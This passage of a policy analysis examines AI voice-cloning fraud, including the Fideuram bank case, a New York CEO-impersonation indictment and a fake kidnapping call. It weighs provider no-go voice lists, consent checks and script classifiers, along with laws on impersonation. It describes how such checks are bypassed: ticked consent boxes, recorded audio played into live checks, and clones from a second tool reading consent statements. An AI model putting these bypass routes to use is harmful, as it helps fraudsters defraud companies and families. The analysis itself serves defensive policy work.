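Prosecutors are investigating a 48-year-old Israeli citizen, but the name they have could be false, according to Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026). Molesini is not under investigation. He resigned in March, citing personal reasons.

Two other Italian banks have reported frauds with cloned voices to the same prosecutors. At one, a manager authorised about €24 million of transactions in May 2026. The money passed through Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain, and investigators recovered part of it in Barcelona. A smaller bank lost about €2 million, some of which was found in Croatia. Il Giornale reported in September that investigators had not linked the three cases.

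The Fideuram case shows whom a list would omit, but not that a particular provider's filter failed, because none of these accounts identifies the cloning tool.

The fraud might also have succeeded without the clone, since fraudsters had evidently taken millions from large companies with less sophisticated methods. il Giornale presents the cloned voice at Fideuram as an advance on earlier deceptions that cost the gambling company Sisal €5.5 million and the engineering group Maire Tecnimont €18 million.

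### The New York indictment

On November 5, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit for a similar fraud on many more companies. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, the scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026 and took more than $129 million. No court has tried these allegations. Police arrested the men in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September, and US extradition requests are pending.

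The group allegedly targeted thousands of companies, often through their accounting departments. An employee would receive an email, apparently from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential transaction. In a phone or video call that followed, the fraudsters used AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The supposed executive told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major law firm. This lawyer was another impostor, who gave the payment instructions. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) adds that the group allegedly converted the proceeds into cryptocurrency.

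The indictment gives exact amounts for six victims.

| Alleged victim | Amount taken |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |
| Total for these six | $31,943,796 |

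These six account for about a quarter of the alleged total. News reports don't name the executives the group imitated, so nobody outside the case can check whether a list would have included them. A few may have been famous, but the head of a hospital system in Missouri or a pet food company in Florida probably isn't, though the accounting staff may hear that person speak at every staff meeting.

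A provider could add the heads of the world's 500 largest companies to its list, which would still be short enough for a good system to match accurately. But a fraudster could then choose a company just below the cut-off, and the amounts in the table suggest that such companies have plenty of money to steal. To cover every company that the group allegedly targeted, the provider would need to list thousands of executives from many countries and replace each one who changed jobs.

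The lawyers are even harder to list, and it is unclear how often the group needed to clone their voices. Prosecutors allege that the group used AI to imitate lawyers as well as executives. They also say that Soall mainly impersonated UK lawyers and had a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". Molesini knew the real Nastasi, but an accountant in Florida has probably never spoken to the London lawyer named in an email. A confident man with a suitable accent could fool that accountant without a cloned voice, so no safeguard on voice cloning would affect the call.

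The US Attorney's release calls the technology "super intelligence" and names no tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). As with Fideuram, the allegations don't show whether the group evaded any provider's list of protected people. If the case goes to trial, evidence from the defendants' computers or accounts might show which services they used.

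### A kidnapping that never happened

One morning in May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter crying, apologising and saying she was scared. Arshad reports that Del Mastro followed the caller's orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. The man eventually sent her to a grocery store to collect her daughter. When her daughter wasn't there, Del Mastro phoned her and found that she had been at work the whole time.

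The evidence that the scammers cloned the voice is that Del Mastro recognised it. But she was terrified and heard only a short clip before the man cut it off, so another woman's sobs might have deceived her. Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people lower their defences when a voice has a similar timbre to one they know. If so, a scammer doesn't need an exact copy.

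No provider's list would have included Del Mastro's daughter. Families can't predict which of their members a scammer will copy, so a list that protected relatives would have to include everyone. A match on that list would not distinguish a fraudulent upload from a legitimate one, so the provider would need to check for consent instead.

A family usually loses far less than a company. Fideuram's missing €36 million, about $41 million at the exchange rate Reuters used, is roughly 7,600 times what Del Mastro lost. But $5,400 may be most of a household's savings, and she doesn't expect to get it back. She also spent five hours believing that her daughter might die, which a count of money leaves out.

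### What the loss figures count

The FBI's latest annual figures, 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses for 2025, leave out people who were too embarrassed to complain or never realised the voice was artificial. They also cover many kinds of scam besides voice cloning and don't show whose voice the scammers copied.

The survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance suggests a much larger problem. Arshad reports that it put Americans' losses to all scams that year at roughly $68 billion. If the 12% that involved AI cost as much on average as the others, they account for about $8 billion, nine times the FBI's figure. But AI scams may cost more or less than others, and victims can only guess whether a voice was real.

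The average losses also differ widely, at about $40,000 per complaint in the FBI's figures and about $4,500 per victim of any kind of scam in Gallup's. AI-related scams may cost more than others. People may also be more likely to contact the FBI after losing a large amount, in which case its figures underrepresent small losses like Del Mastro's.

One large case can greatly affect totals of this size. The $129 million in the New York indictment equals about a seventh of all the AI-related losses the FBI recorded for 2025, though the alleged scheme lasted more than a year and some of its victims were abroad.

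### How much harm a list can prevent

A variant of the earlier formula separates the provider's detection rate from what blocked fraudsters do next. Let *c*, for coverage, be the share of all impersonation harm that comes from copying people on the list (*a* in the earlier formula). Let *d* be the share of attempts to copy those people that a provider detects, and *r* the share of blocked attackers who then succeed with another tool. Then

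share of harm prevented = *c* × *d* × (1 − *r*).

If *c* is 10%, *d* is 90% and *r* is 50%, the list prevents 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 4.5% of the harm. All of these inputs are assumptions, and the table shows how the result changes with them.

| Situation | *c* | *d* | *r* | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10% | 90% | 50% | 4.5% |
| The provider detects every attempt | 10% | 100% | 50% | 5% |
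| Half the attackers start with a tool that has no list | 10% | 45% | 50% | 2.25% |
| Most blocked attackers find another tool | 10% | 90% | 90% | 0.9% |
| The provider detects every attempt and nobody switches | 10% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| The list covers three times as much harm | 30% | 90% | 50% | 13.5% |

Coverage is again the ceiling, and perfect detection adds only half a percentage point to the starting example.

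Researchers have measured only part of *d*, in laboratory tests of voice matching and in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test of May 2024, which is closer to real use. In that test, ElevenLabs blocked 63% of the attempts on its own tool, but those blocked attempts were only about 10% of the attempts across all six tools. A fraudster who chose one of the six at random would have had about that chance of being blocked.

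Nobody has measured *r*. The same test showed that a user whom ElevenLabs refused had good alternatives, but not how many people would have tried them. Someone making a joke about a politician may give up after one refusal, while a gang that hopes to get €95 million from a bank will try every tool it can find. *r* is therefore likely to be highest for the frauds that cost the most, and a single average for all attackers would make a list look more effective against those frauds than it is.

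Nobody has measured *c* either, and its value depends on the unit. Reports identify the copied voice in two of the Italian cases, as that of Crosetto, a minister, and Nastasi, a lawyer. A list of prominent people would include Crosetto and omit Nastasi, so *c* is 50% if one counts frauds. It is about 1% if one counts the money sent, because Moratti paid €0.94 million in the Crosetto case and Fideuram paid €95 million in the Nastasi case. Two cases are far too few for an estimate. Including harm that can't be measured in money, such as that done by a fake that keeps voters at home, would raise *c*.

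Press reports and court cases probably make *c* look too low. If a list stops a fraudster who then gives up, there is no victim to report it, so the public mostly hears about impersonations that a list did not prevent.

A longer list raises *c*, but it can lower *d*. In Lin and colleagues' test with one reference recording per person, the share of recordings recognised fell from 69% on a list of 600 people to 21% on a list of 6,000. If the longer list doubled *c* from 10% to 20% and *r* stayed at 50%, the share of harm prevented would fall from about 3.5% to 2.1%. The system recognised 87% of recordings when it had five reference recordings per person and was allowed more false matches. At that rate, the longer list would prevent 8.7% of the harm.

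An automatic check on uploads may be worth having even if it prevents only 4.5% of losses. Applied to the FBI's figure of $893 million, that would save about $40 million a year. But the other 95.5% of losses would remain, so most of the protection for companies and families has to come from other measures.

### Calling back, second approval and delay

Molesini could have phoned Messina on a number he already had. In this check, known as a call-back, the person who receives a request contacts the supposed sender through a channel the sender did not supply. It works because an impostor can copy a voice or fake a caller ID but usually can't answer the real person's phone.

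In the New York scheme, the employees were supposed to contact the lawyer, so speaking to a second person would have seemed like a precaution, but according to prosecutors, that person was part of the fraud. To check such a request, an employee has to find the law firm's number independently, from an old contract or the firm's public website, and ignore the one in the email. Even then, the call-back can fail if the fraudster has taken over the real person's phone or account.

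Fraudsters also try to stop their victims from checking. On October 8, 2024, an employee at a major New York investment bank received an email in the chief executive's name about a deal. The sender used an e-signature platform, attached a confidentiality agreement and named an outside lawyer for the employee to phone, according to Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* (2026). Under a handwritten script, if the employee asked whether anyone else had signed such an agreement, the lawyer was to say that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. Brinsa points out that this could make asking a colleague feel like going around the chief executive.

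A company can weaken this tactic by telling its staff beforehand that they can always call back to check a request, even a confidential one from the chief executive. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs* advises people to be suspicious of secrecy and urgency, and to ask themselves whether a senior leader would normally contact them. That question would have helped an accountant more than it would have helped Molesini, who could expect to hear from the head of the parent company.

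The employee at the New York bank authorised a transfer of $2.85 million. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that the operations department stopped it at the last moment. The accounts of the case don't explain what made the department suspicious. The fraud failed because people who had not been on the calls could still stop the payment, which is the purpose of requiring a second approver.

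At Fideuram, the chairman and the finance director were both involved before the money left, but the finance director was acting on the chairman's instruction. A second approver adds little protection if they only confirm that the first person really made the request. They need to verify the reason for the payment themselves and have the authority to refuse someone more senior.

A second approver adds more protection when the two approvers' errors are independent. Suppose an impostor can deceive any one approver 20% of the time. If two approvers check the request separately and their errors are independent, the impostor deceives both 4% of the time. If the second accepts whatever the first believes, the impostor still deceives both 20% of the time. The actual rate will usually be between 4% and 20%, because the same forged email may convince both approvers.

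Several people on one call do not count as independent approvers. In 2024 a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25.6 million after a video call with fakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He had suspected phishing, but the familiar faces and voices overcame his doubts.

A delay can protect a company when both approvers make a mistake. Fideuram's controls detected the fraud soon after the transfers, and the bank recovered much of the money because the fraudsters had not yet moved all of it on. Il Post explains that a receiving bank may be able to freeze stolen funds if it learns of the fraud promptly, while the money is still in the account. If Fideuram had held large first payments to new accounts for a day, the same controls might have detected the fraud while all €95 million was still in Italy. The drawback is that genuine deals,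 some of them urgent, would also wait a day. A limit on unusually large payments might not have helped, since the amount was ordinary for the kind of deal the fraudsters described.

Families can use the same methods, even without an operations department. Del Mastro discovered the truth as soon as she called her daughter. The scammer had made that difficult by giving her constant orders, asking whether anyone was with her and telling her not to speak. Someone else in the house could have made the call for her, or she could have texted a relative while he talked.

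The code word that Hyun recommends works if the supposed daughter is on the line, because a scammer who has only her voice won't know the word. In Del Mastro's case, the man played a clip and cut it off, so there was nobody to ask for the word. He could also have claimed that the daughter was too frightened to remember it. A parent who hears such an excuse still has to call the daughter's own number, either after hanging up or from another phone.

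## Rules keyed to consent and deception

Calling back to verify a caller works whether the voice sounds like a minister's or a daughter's. Providers can also make their rules depend less on whose voice is copied by asking what the user is doing with it. The large providers already have such written rules, but they mix three tests: whether the speaker agreed, whether the user intends to deceive someone, and whether the result does harm.

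### Three tests in the providers' policies

Google's impersonation policy for YouTube combines all three tests. It prohibits impersonation that is unauthorised, may mislead viewers and could harm the site's community. Read literally, it permits a fake that the depicted person never approved, as long as nobody is likely to believe it. Moderators also consider whether a video is parody and whether it features public officials or well-known people, although the policy doesn't specify whether fame should count for or against allowing the video.

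Google's policy for its generative AI tools focuses mainly on deception, and its impersonation rule covers both the living and the dead. A separate rule prohibits using personal data or biometrics without legally required consent.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit using a person's voice or likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A user can break this rule without meaning to deceive anyone. Another rule, which doesn't mention consent, prohibits deceit, fraud and impersonation. If a chief executive let sales staff call customers using a clone of the executive's voice, the calls would comply with the consent rule but probably break the deceit rule.

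OpenAI is stricter about Prompt-to-Voice, a tool that creates a synthetic voice from a written description. Its *Service terms* (2026) require customers to get express consent before reproducing any person's voice and to disclose that the speech is AI-generated. Consent is hard to check because there is no voice sample. A user could keep adjusting the description of a newsreader's accent, pitch and pace until the result sounded like the newsreader.

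ElevenLabs already prohibited impersonating private people without their consent, and anything intended to harm others, before it introduced its list in early 2024, according to GZERO Media. Under its current policy, ElevenLabs may require prior approval or extra safeguards for risky uses, and users can appeal its decisions.

The music company LANDR's *Prohibited Use Policy for Generative AI Services* separately prohibits replicating a voice without consent or legal right, in a way that harms the person, or to deceive others about whether AI generated it. Deceiving people about the use of AI is different from deceiving them about who is speaking. A robocall could disclose that it uses an AI version of the mayor's voice and still falsely imply that the mayor approved the message. Google warns YouTube creators that disclosing the use of AI doesn't entitle them to impersonate anyone.

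The tests can give different answers about the same clone. Suppose a man clones his uncle's voice without consent and uses it to lure his mother to a surprise party. She is deceived, but nobody is harmed. A labelled sketch about a president lacks consent but deceives nobody. A fraudster whose victim hangs up has no consent and intends to deceive, but has so far done little harm. A provider that acted only on harm would leave that fraudster free to call the next person, which is a good reason for ElevenLabs to treat failed attempts as violations.

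Harm usually occurs after the audio leaves the tool, on someone else's telephone, and the provider may never hear about it. A harm test is therefore more useful for deciding how severely to punish a user than whether to make the clone.

### How a consent check works

The simplest check is a box that users tick to declare that they have the right to clone the voice. A fraudster can tick it too, so it proves nothing about the speaker, but it gives the provider clear grounds for closing the account later.

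A provider can instead require a recording of the speaker reading a fixed consent statement. This is harder to fake from existing audio, because few people have recorded themselves agreeing to a company's cloning terms. But the words are the same every time, so a fraudster can prepare the recording in advance with another cloning tool and reuse it.

A stronger check uses a random sentence, and has up to five steps:

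1. The provider generates a new sentence and shows it to the user.
2. The speaker reads it into a microphone within a short time limit.
3. Speech recognition software transcribes the reading and compares the words with the sentence.
4. The system computes speaker embeddings for the reading and for the uploaded sample, and tests whether their similarity reaches the match threshold.
5. A detector looks for signs that the reading came from a loudspeaker or a speech model.

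If the provider skips the transcription, a fraudster can play any existing recording of the speaker. Without the embedding comparison, the fraudster can read the sentence in their own voice.

This check is much easier than matching against a list, because each upload requires only one comparison, between the reading and the sample. With an equal error rate of 1%, one honest speaker in a hundred would have to read again, and about one stranger in a hundred would pass as the speaker. These rates wouldn't rise even if the provider protected everyone in the world.

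A fraudster is unlikely to rely on sounding like the victim by chance, though, because they can type the random sentence into another cloning tool and play the result. Some open-weight models are fast enough to do this within any reasonable time limit. The check then depends on the detector in the last step. But anyone who can do this already has a working clone, and needs the provider only if its clones sound better or are easier to use.

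A fraudster could also get the real person to read the sentence. People are used to proving their identity on the phone, and someone posing as a bank could ask them to repeat a few words "for security".

Even a genuine reading shows only that the speaker agreed to be cloned at that moment. An actor may agree to be cloned for an audiobook and later find the clone used to sell a fake investment. To respect the limits of consent, a provider would have to record what the speaker agreed to and check later scripts against it.

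For patients who can no longer speak, a provider can have employees examine medical documents and old recordings instead of requiring a live reading, but this takes longer, and a fraudster could forge the documents. Most honest users can pass a live reading in seconds, so only a few would need the slower check.

### Consumer Reports' assessment of six products

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests consumer products, assessed six companies' voice-cloning tools in March 2025. Its summary, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concludes that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. IT Brew (2025) reported that the researchers used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee. The table combines press accounts of what each product required.

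| Product | Evidence of consent required | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A ticked box | Anyone can tick it |
| Speechify | A ticked box | Anyone can tick it |
| PlayHT | A ticked box | Anyone can tick it |
| Lovo | A ticked box | Anyone can tick it |
| Resemble AI | Audio recorded in real time | The researchers played a recording from a computer |
| Descript | A recorded consent statement | A clone from another service could read it |

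IT Brew reported that users could easily bypass Descript's check, while NBC Miami called it somewhat effective and difficult to falsify without another cloning service. Both descriptions are fair, because the required statement stops someone who has only a video of the victim, but a second cloning tool that could fake the statement is easy to find.

The companies also knew little about their customers. Thomas Claburn reported in The Register that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address to open an account. ElevenLabs charged $5 to create a clone, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. That is a trivial amount for a fraudster who hopes to make thousands.

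ElevenLabs responded that its safeguards included customer screening, no-go voices and a live-reading test called Voice CAPTCHA. But the researchers had cloned the employee's voice after ticking a box, so the company evidently did not apply that test to every clone.

Ten months earlier, ElevenLabs had been the only company to block any attempts in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test of politicians' voices. In the later test, which used a private employee's voice, it did no better than three competitors without a comparable list.

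Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the study covered a small sample, relied partly on what companies reported about themselves and did not get replies from all of them. These limits matter little for the finding about ticked boxes, since the researchers could see what the tools required. But the study does not measure how many people misuse these products, or how many would give up if they had to read a sentence.

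Consumer Reports recommended that companies require a unique consent statement for each request and watermark their audio, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). By July 2026, Speechify appeared to require such statements. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared with UCLA law students and addressed to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes a prompt to read a specific script aloud. However, Speechify accepted a recording with different words when the testers played one. Users could also skip the reading by uploading a file and ticking a box, as before.

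The testers cloned Biden's voice from one of his speeches and had the clone repeat the message of the 2024 New Hampshire robocall. Speechify had a status-based rule, which it enforced by having users tick another box to declare that the voice they were submitting was not that of a celebrity or political figure. The company had also promoted a "Barack Obama voice simulator", which appeared in the product as "Mr. President". The complaint presents one side of a dispute, and the lack of evidence it reports that Obama had agreed doesn't prove that he hadn't. The test of the reading prompt is stronger evidence, because anyone with an account could repeat it.

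Speechify's prompt may be worse than a ticked box in one respect, because someone who sees it could reasonably believe that the company verifies the speaker, and so trust the service more than its safeguards justify.

### How a provider can look for deception

A deception rule can also cover impostors who copy no real person's voice. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that users had posed as law firms, a dating agency and US officials, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026).

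To detect such uses, a provider can score each script before generating the speech, using a text classifier trained on examples of honest and fraudulent text. The provider can refuse scripts that score above a threshold or have an employee review them. Common warning signs are a demand for gift cards or a wire transfer, a claim to be calling from the police or tax office, a tight deadline and a request for secrecy. Each of these can be innocent, so the score has to depend on their combination.

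The Consumer Federation of America tested Speechify with scripts that contain most of these signs. In one, a supposed grandchild asked for $5,000 in bail money by Zelle or wire transfer and begged the grandmother not to tell the parents. In another, a boss asked an employee to buy five $100 Apple gift cards and send photos of the codes. Speechify generated audio for all of them without a warning. A competent classifier would probably catch such obvious examples, which suggests that the company wasn't checking scripts. The company also states in its terms that it doesn't systematically review what users submit.

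Other frauds work without anything suspicious in the script. At Fideuram, the account details came by email, so the lawyer's cloned voice may only have had to reassure the chairman that the deal was in order, in sentences a real lawyer could also record. Fraudsters who expect a classifier to check the script can put the demand for money in a text message and use the cloned voice for an ordinary greeting.

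Voice changers convert the fraudster's own speech into another voice, so there is no script for a provider to check. The provider would have to transcribe and judge the conversation as it happened. By the time the fraudster mentioned money, the victim would already have heard several minutes of a familiar voice.

A classifier also flags honest scripts by mistake. To use invented numbers, suppose users submit a million scripts, of which 100 are fraudulent. A classifier that catches 90% of the frauds and flags 0.5% of the honest scripts would flag 90 frauds and about 5,000 innocent texts, so fewer than one flagged script in fifty would be fraudulent. Lists have the same problem because honest users greatly outnumber fraudsters. Crime novels and videos that teach pensioners to recognise scams would be especially likely to trigger a refusal. A provider could reduce the damage by asking for a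 live consent reading when it flags a script, instead of refusing at once.

Google combines automated systems with human review to detect misuse of its AI tools. It notifies users of confirmed violations, may restrict repeat violators and lets users appeal. Reviewers can consider context that a classifier would miss, but they see only what the user did inside the tool.

Intent often becomes clear only after the audio is used. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a campaign advertisement, labelled as parody, with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice. Elon Musk then shared it on X without the label. The audio was the same in both posts, so no check during generation could have distinguished them. A fraudster can also lie to the provider by saying that a fake ransom call is for a film. The provider may be able to trace the audio and close the account, but only after someone has complained.

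Conduct-based rules also fail when someone runs an open-weight model at home. In the earlier formula for harm prevented, *c* × *d* × (1 − *r*), such a rule raises the coverage *c* to nearly 100% because it protects everyone. It doesn't lower *r*, the share of blocked attackers who succeed with another tool, and its detection rate *d* may be poor.

In the starting example, a list prevented 4.5% of the harm. If *r* stays at 50%, a conduct-based rule needs to detect only 9% of harmful attempts to match that. A working consent check could probably do so, though nobody has measured one in real use. A box that users tick to confirm consent might not, because it stops only people who are unwilling to lie.

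### Parody without permission

Satirists have reason to object to both lists and consent checks. A list blocks imitations of the voices of presidents, ministers and billionaires, the people the public has most reason to mock. A pure consent rule is no better, because it lets everyone veto imitations of themselves, and a president is unlikely to approve a sketch that makes him look foolish.

The US Supreme Court recognised a similar problem with copyright in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman". It reasoned that artists seldom license parodies that ridicule their own work. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), it had denied a famous preacher damages for the distress caused by a crude parody that nobody could reasonably have taken as fact. Neither decision forces a private company to clone a voice, but if all the major providers refuse to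 do so without the speaker's consent, amateur satirists lose a tool that powerful people can still use on their own voices.

One reply is that comedians don't need voice cloning. They imitated presidents long before it existed, and no upload check prevents a human impression. That is a reasonable answer for a television programme that can hire an impressionist, but less so for a student who can't do impressions.

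Providers can also exempt clearly labeled parody. Google's AI policy comes close to this by prohibiting only undisclosed impersonation, and it allows exceptions when the public benefits substantially. A label addresses the danger directly, because listeners who know the president didn't say something are unlikely to act on it.

The label has to stay with the recording, however. If Kohls' video had included a spoken announcement, Musk's followers could have heard it even after the written label was gone, unless someone had edited the announcement out. Many satirists would dislike such an announcement because it spoils the joke. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, challenged Hawaii's law on election deepfakes partly because the state required disclaimers.

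The target also matters. Classmates could bully a pupil with a labelled "parody" of her, which could hurt her even if nobody believed it. A provider could therefore permit labelled parody of public figures and require consent for everyone else. It would still need to decide who is a public figure, as it does for a list, but mistakes would do less damage. If it wrongly treated a town clerk as a private person, a comedian would have to drop a sketch, whereas the same mistake with a list would leave the clerk off it and exposed to fraud.

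### Laws that protect people who aren't famous

Legislators have faced the same choice between basing rules on consent and basing them on deception. Several general laws and bills apply regardless of how well known the person is, unlike the state laws that protect candidates before an election.

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (in force since April 2024) targets deception by prohibiting people from falsely posing, in commerce, as a government body, a business or an officer of either. Officers include employees and agents, and local governments count, so a sheriff's captain has the same protection as the secretary of state. The rule also covers a law firm's partner, but not a private person such as someone's daughter, because she represents neither a government nor a business. Someone who fakes her kidnapping still commits fraud under other laws.

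In February 2024, the FTC proposed to close that gap by prohibiting the impersonation of individuals. The proposal would also have made companies liable for supplying goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, would be used for illegal impersonation (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2024). That could have given cloning providers a strong financial reason to check for consent. Before a hearing in January 2025, the FTC set the liability clause aside and kept the proposed ban on impersonating individuals.

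The proposal then stalled. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* describes a petition asking the agency to resume work on it. In January 2026, Chris Mufarrige, the FTC's head of consumer protection, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its rulemaking, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule* (2026) reports that when the agency reconsidered the rule in September 2026, it asked instead whether to update it to deal with online platforms whose advertising systems may promote impersonation scams. The rule's title still mentioned only governments and businesses.

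By late October 2026, the FTC said it had won more than $80 million for consumers since the rule took effect, according to Newsroom America. People reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams of all kinds in 2025, according to FTC data cited by the Consumer Federation of America. The money won in two and a half years equals about 2% of that one year's reported losses.

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, in force since July 2024, is based on consent. The legislature passed it with musicians in mind, but it gives every individual a property right in their voice, including simulations of it. People can also sue anyone who supplies a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation. Providers of general cloning services can argue that their tools' primary purpose is legitimate. The Consumer Federation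 of America alleges that Speechify violated the act, but no court has ruled on its complaint. The act exempts satire and parody to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

Pennsylvania's digital forgery law adds a test of harm. It penalises making and distributing a realistic fake of a person without consent. The Consumer Federation of America argues that using such a fake for fraud or theft should be a third-degree felony.

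The NO FAKES bill would create a right in voice and likeness across the United States. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026), but it still needs to pass the full Senate and the House. Its co-sponsor Marsha Blackburn said it would protect "students and everyday Americans" as well as artists (Ripon Advance, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, 2026). A few senators had concerns about free speech that they expected to resolve before the full Senate votes (Law360, *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*).

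Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the bill would require online platforms to remove fakes that the person depicted had not licensed. This would help a school principal whose cloned voice was spreading on social media. It would do little for someone who received a fake voicemail from a sheriff's captain, because the voicemail isn't posted on a platform.

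Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025, as an amendment to its copyright law. The proposal would let anyone, famous or not, demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice shared without their consent, with exceptions for parody and satire. The government planned for it to take effect on March 31, 2026. Like the American bill, it mainly concerns fakes shared publicly.

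### Six requests under three rules

The table compares how a list of prominent people, a live consent check, and a deception rule with a script check would handle six requests. The results hold if the provider makes no exceptions, its matching works, and the people impersonated in the three frauds are not on the list. The patient's voice survives only on old recordings.

| Request | List | Consent check | Deception rule |
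|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled satire of a president | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A sheriff's fake warrant call | Allows | Blocks | Blocks, if the script demands payment |
| A fake lawyer confirming a transfer | Allows | Blocks | Prohibits, but probably misses |
| A patient's restored voice | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| A candidate's licensed translation | Blocks | Allows | Allows, if listeners know it is AI |
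| A daughter's fake distress call | Allows | Blocks | Prohibits, but may miss |

The list gives the right result only for the patient. It allows all three frauds and blocks the legitimate satire and translation. It would work better on other requests, such as one for an unlabelled fake of the president telling people not to vote.

The consent check blocks all three frauds unless the fraudster can fake the reading. But it also blocks the patient and the satirist, because neither can supply a live reading by the person whose voice they need.

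The deception rule gives the right answer in all six cases, but the provider would probably fail to enforce it in two. The lawyer's script sounds like normal business. The distress call leads to a ransom demand, but in Deborah Del Mastro's case the supposed daughter never mentioned money, so a classifier given only her words could have mislabeled them as a scene from a radio play.

The translation raises a smaller problem. In 2023, Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, called residents with an AI version of his voice speaking Mandarin, Yiddish and other languages he doesn't speak. He had obviously consented, but critics objected that the calls misled people about his abilities. Disclosing the use of AI at the start of each call would have dealt with that. OpenAI also prohibits using its tools for political campaigning, even when the candidate has consented and listeners know the voice is AI-generated.

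A provider could combine the rules by requiring a live consent reading by default, letting employees approve patients individually, permitting labelled parody of public figures and checking every script for fraud. This would handle all six requests correctly in principle, but fraudsters could try to misuse each exception. Someone with a stolen voicemail could pose as a patient's son, so the provider would need to see the patient on a video call or hear from a doctor. Someone who wanted to fake a president could claim to be a satirist. The provider could make that less useful by inserting the spoken label itself and repeating it during the recording, which would make it harder to remove than a caption.

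## What providers' enforcement records show

A provider that runs a list, a consent check and a script check on the same uploads could count how much impersonation each one stops. ElevenLabs has all three (no-go voices, Voice CAPTCHA and automated moderation), but its public pages on safety and elections report no results for any of them. The most detailed account of tracing and punishing an impersonator comes from US regulators and courts, and concerns the fake Biden robocall of January 2024.

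### Tracing the fake Biden call

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, reconstructed the scheme from emails, payment records and interviews. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the political consultant Steve Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician, at 8:57 a.m. on Saturday, January 20. The magician made the recording with ElevenLabs and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid $150 for the work.

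The next evening, a calling company phoned likely Democratic voters and played the recording, which urged them to "save" their votes for November. Kramer had asked for about 25,000 calls, but the company had placed 9,581 by 7:12 p.m., so the common claim that the call reached tens of thousands of voters is too high.

Kramer made the calls appear to come from a Democrat leading a campaign to write in Biden's name on the primary ballot. Confused voters called the number back. The Democrat had received about eleven calls by 8 p.m. and alerted the state attorney general's office the next morning.

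Investigators could trace both the calls and the voice. An industry group that tracks illegal robocalls identified Lingo Telecom as the first phone company to carry some of the calls. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation. Life Corporation then named a sister company, Voice Broadcasting, and identified Kramer as the client.

The voice in the Biden robocall was harder to trace. In *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, Balasubramaniyan (2024), the chief executive of the voice-fraud detection company Pindrop, explains the company's method. Pindrop removed silence and noise from the 39-second clip, divided it into 155 quarter-second segments, and scored each for signs of synthetic speech. Speech generators leave slightly different traces in their output, so Pindrop compared the clip with samples from 122 of them. It estimated a 99% likelihood that the audio came from ElevenLabs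 or a system with similar components.

ElevenLabs' detector failed on the phone recording of the fake Biden call, which was the only version available at first. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) report in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs…* that the detector gave the recording a 2% likelihood of being synthetic or coming from ElevenLabs, but gave 84% for a version Pindrop had cleaned. The detector needed the original audio file, which people who receive a fake phone call don't have.

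A person familiar with the matter told Murphy and colleagues that after learning of Pindrop's findings, ElevenLabs traced the recording to a user and suspended the account. The news came out by January 27, four days after the primary. ElevenLabs can link audio to accounts, but it apparently needed outsiders to alert it to the recording.

According to Nover's *Hello?*, ElevenLabs introduced its no-go list only in February, after the robocall, so the call can't count as a failure of the list. A working list would probably have blocked the clone, since ElevenLabs blocked every attempt to copy Biden in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test that May. A live consent check might have stopped it too, because the magician would have needed Biden to read a sentence aloud. ElevenLabs had grounds for the ban under its existing rule against harmful impersonation, but the calls had gone out before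 it acted.

### Penalties and an acquittal

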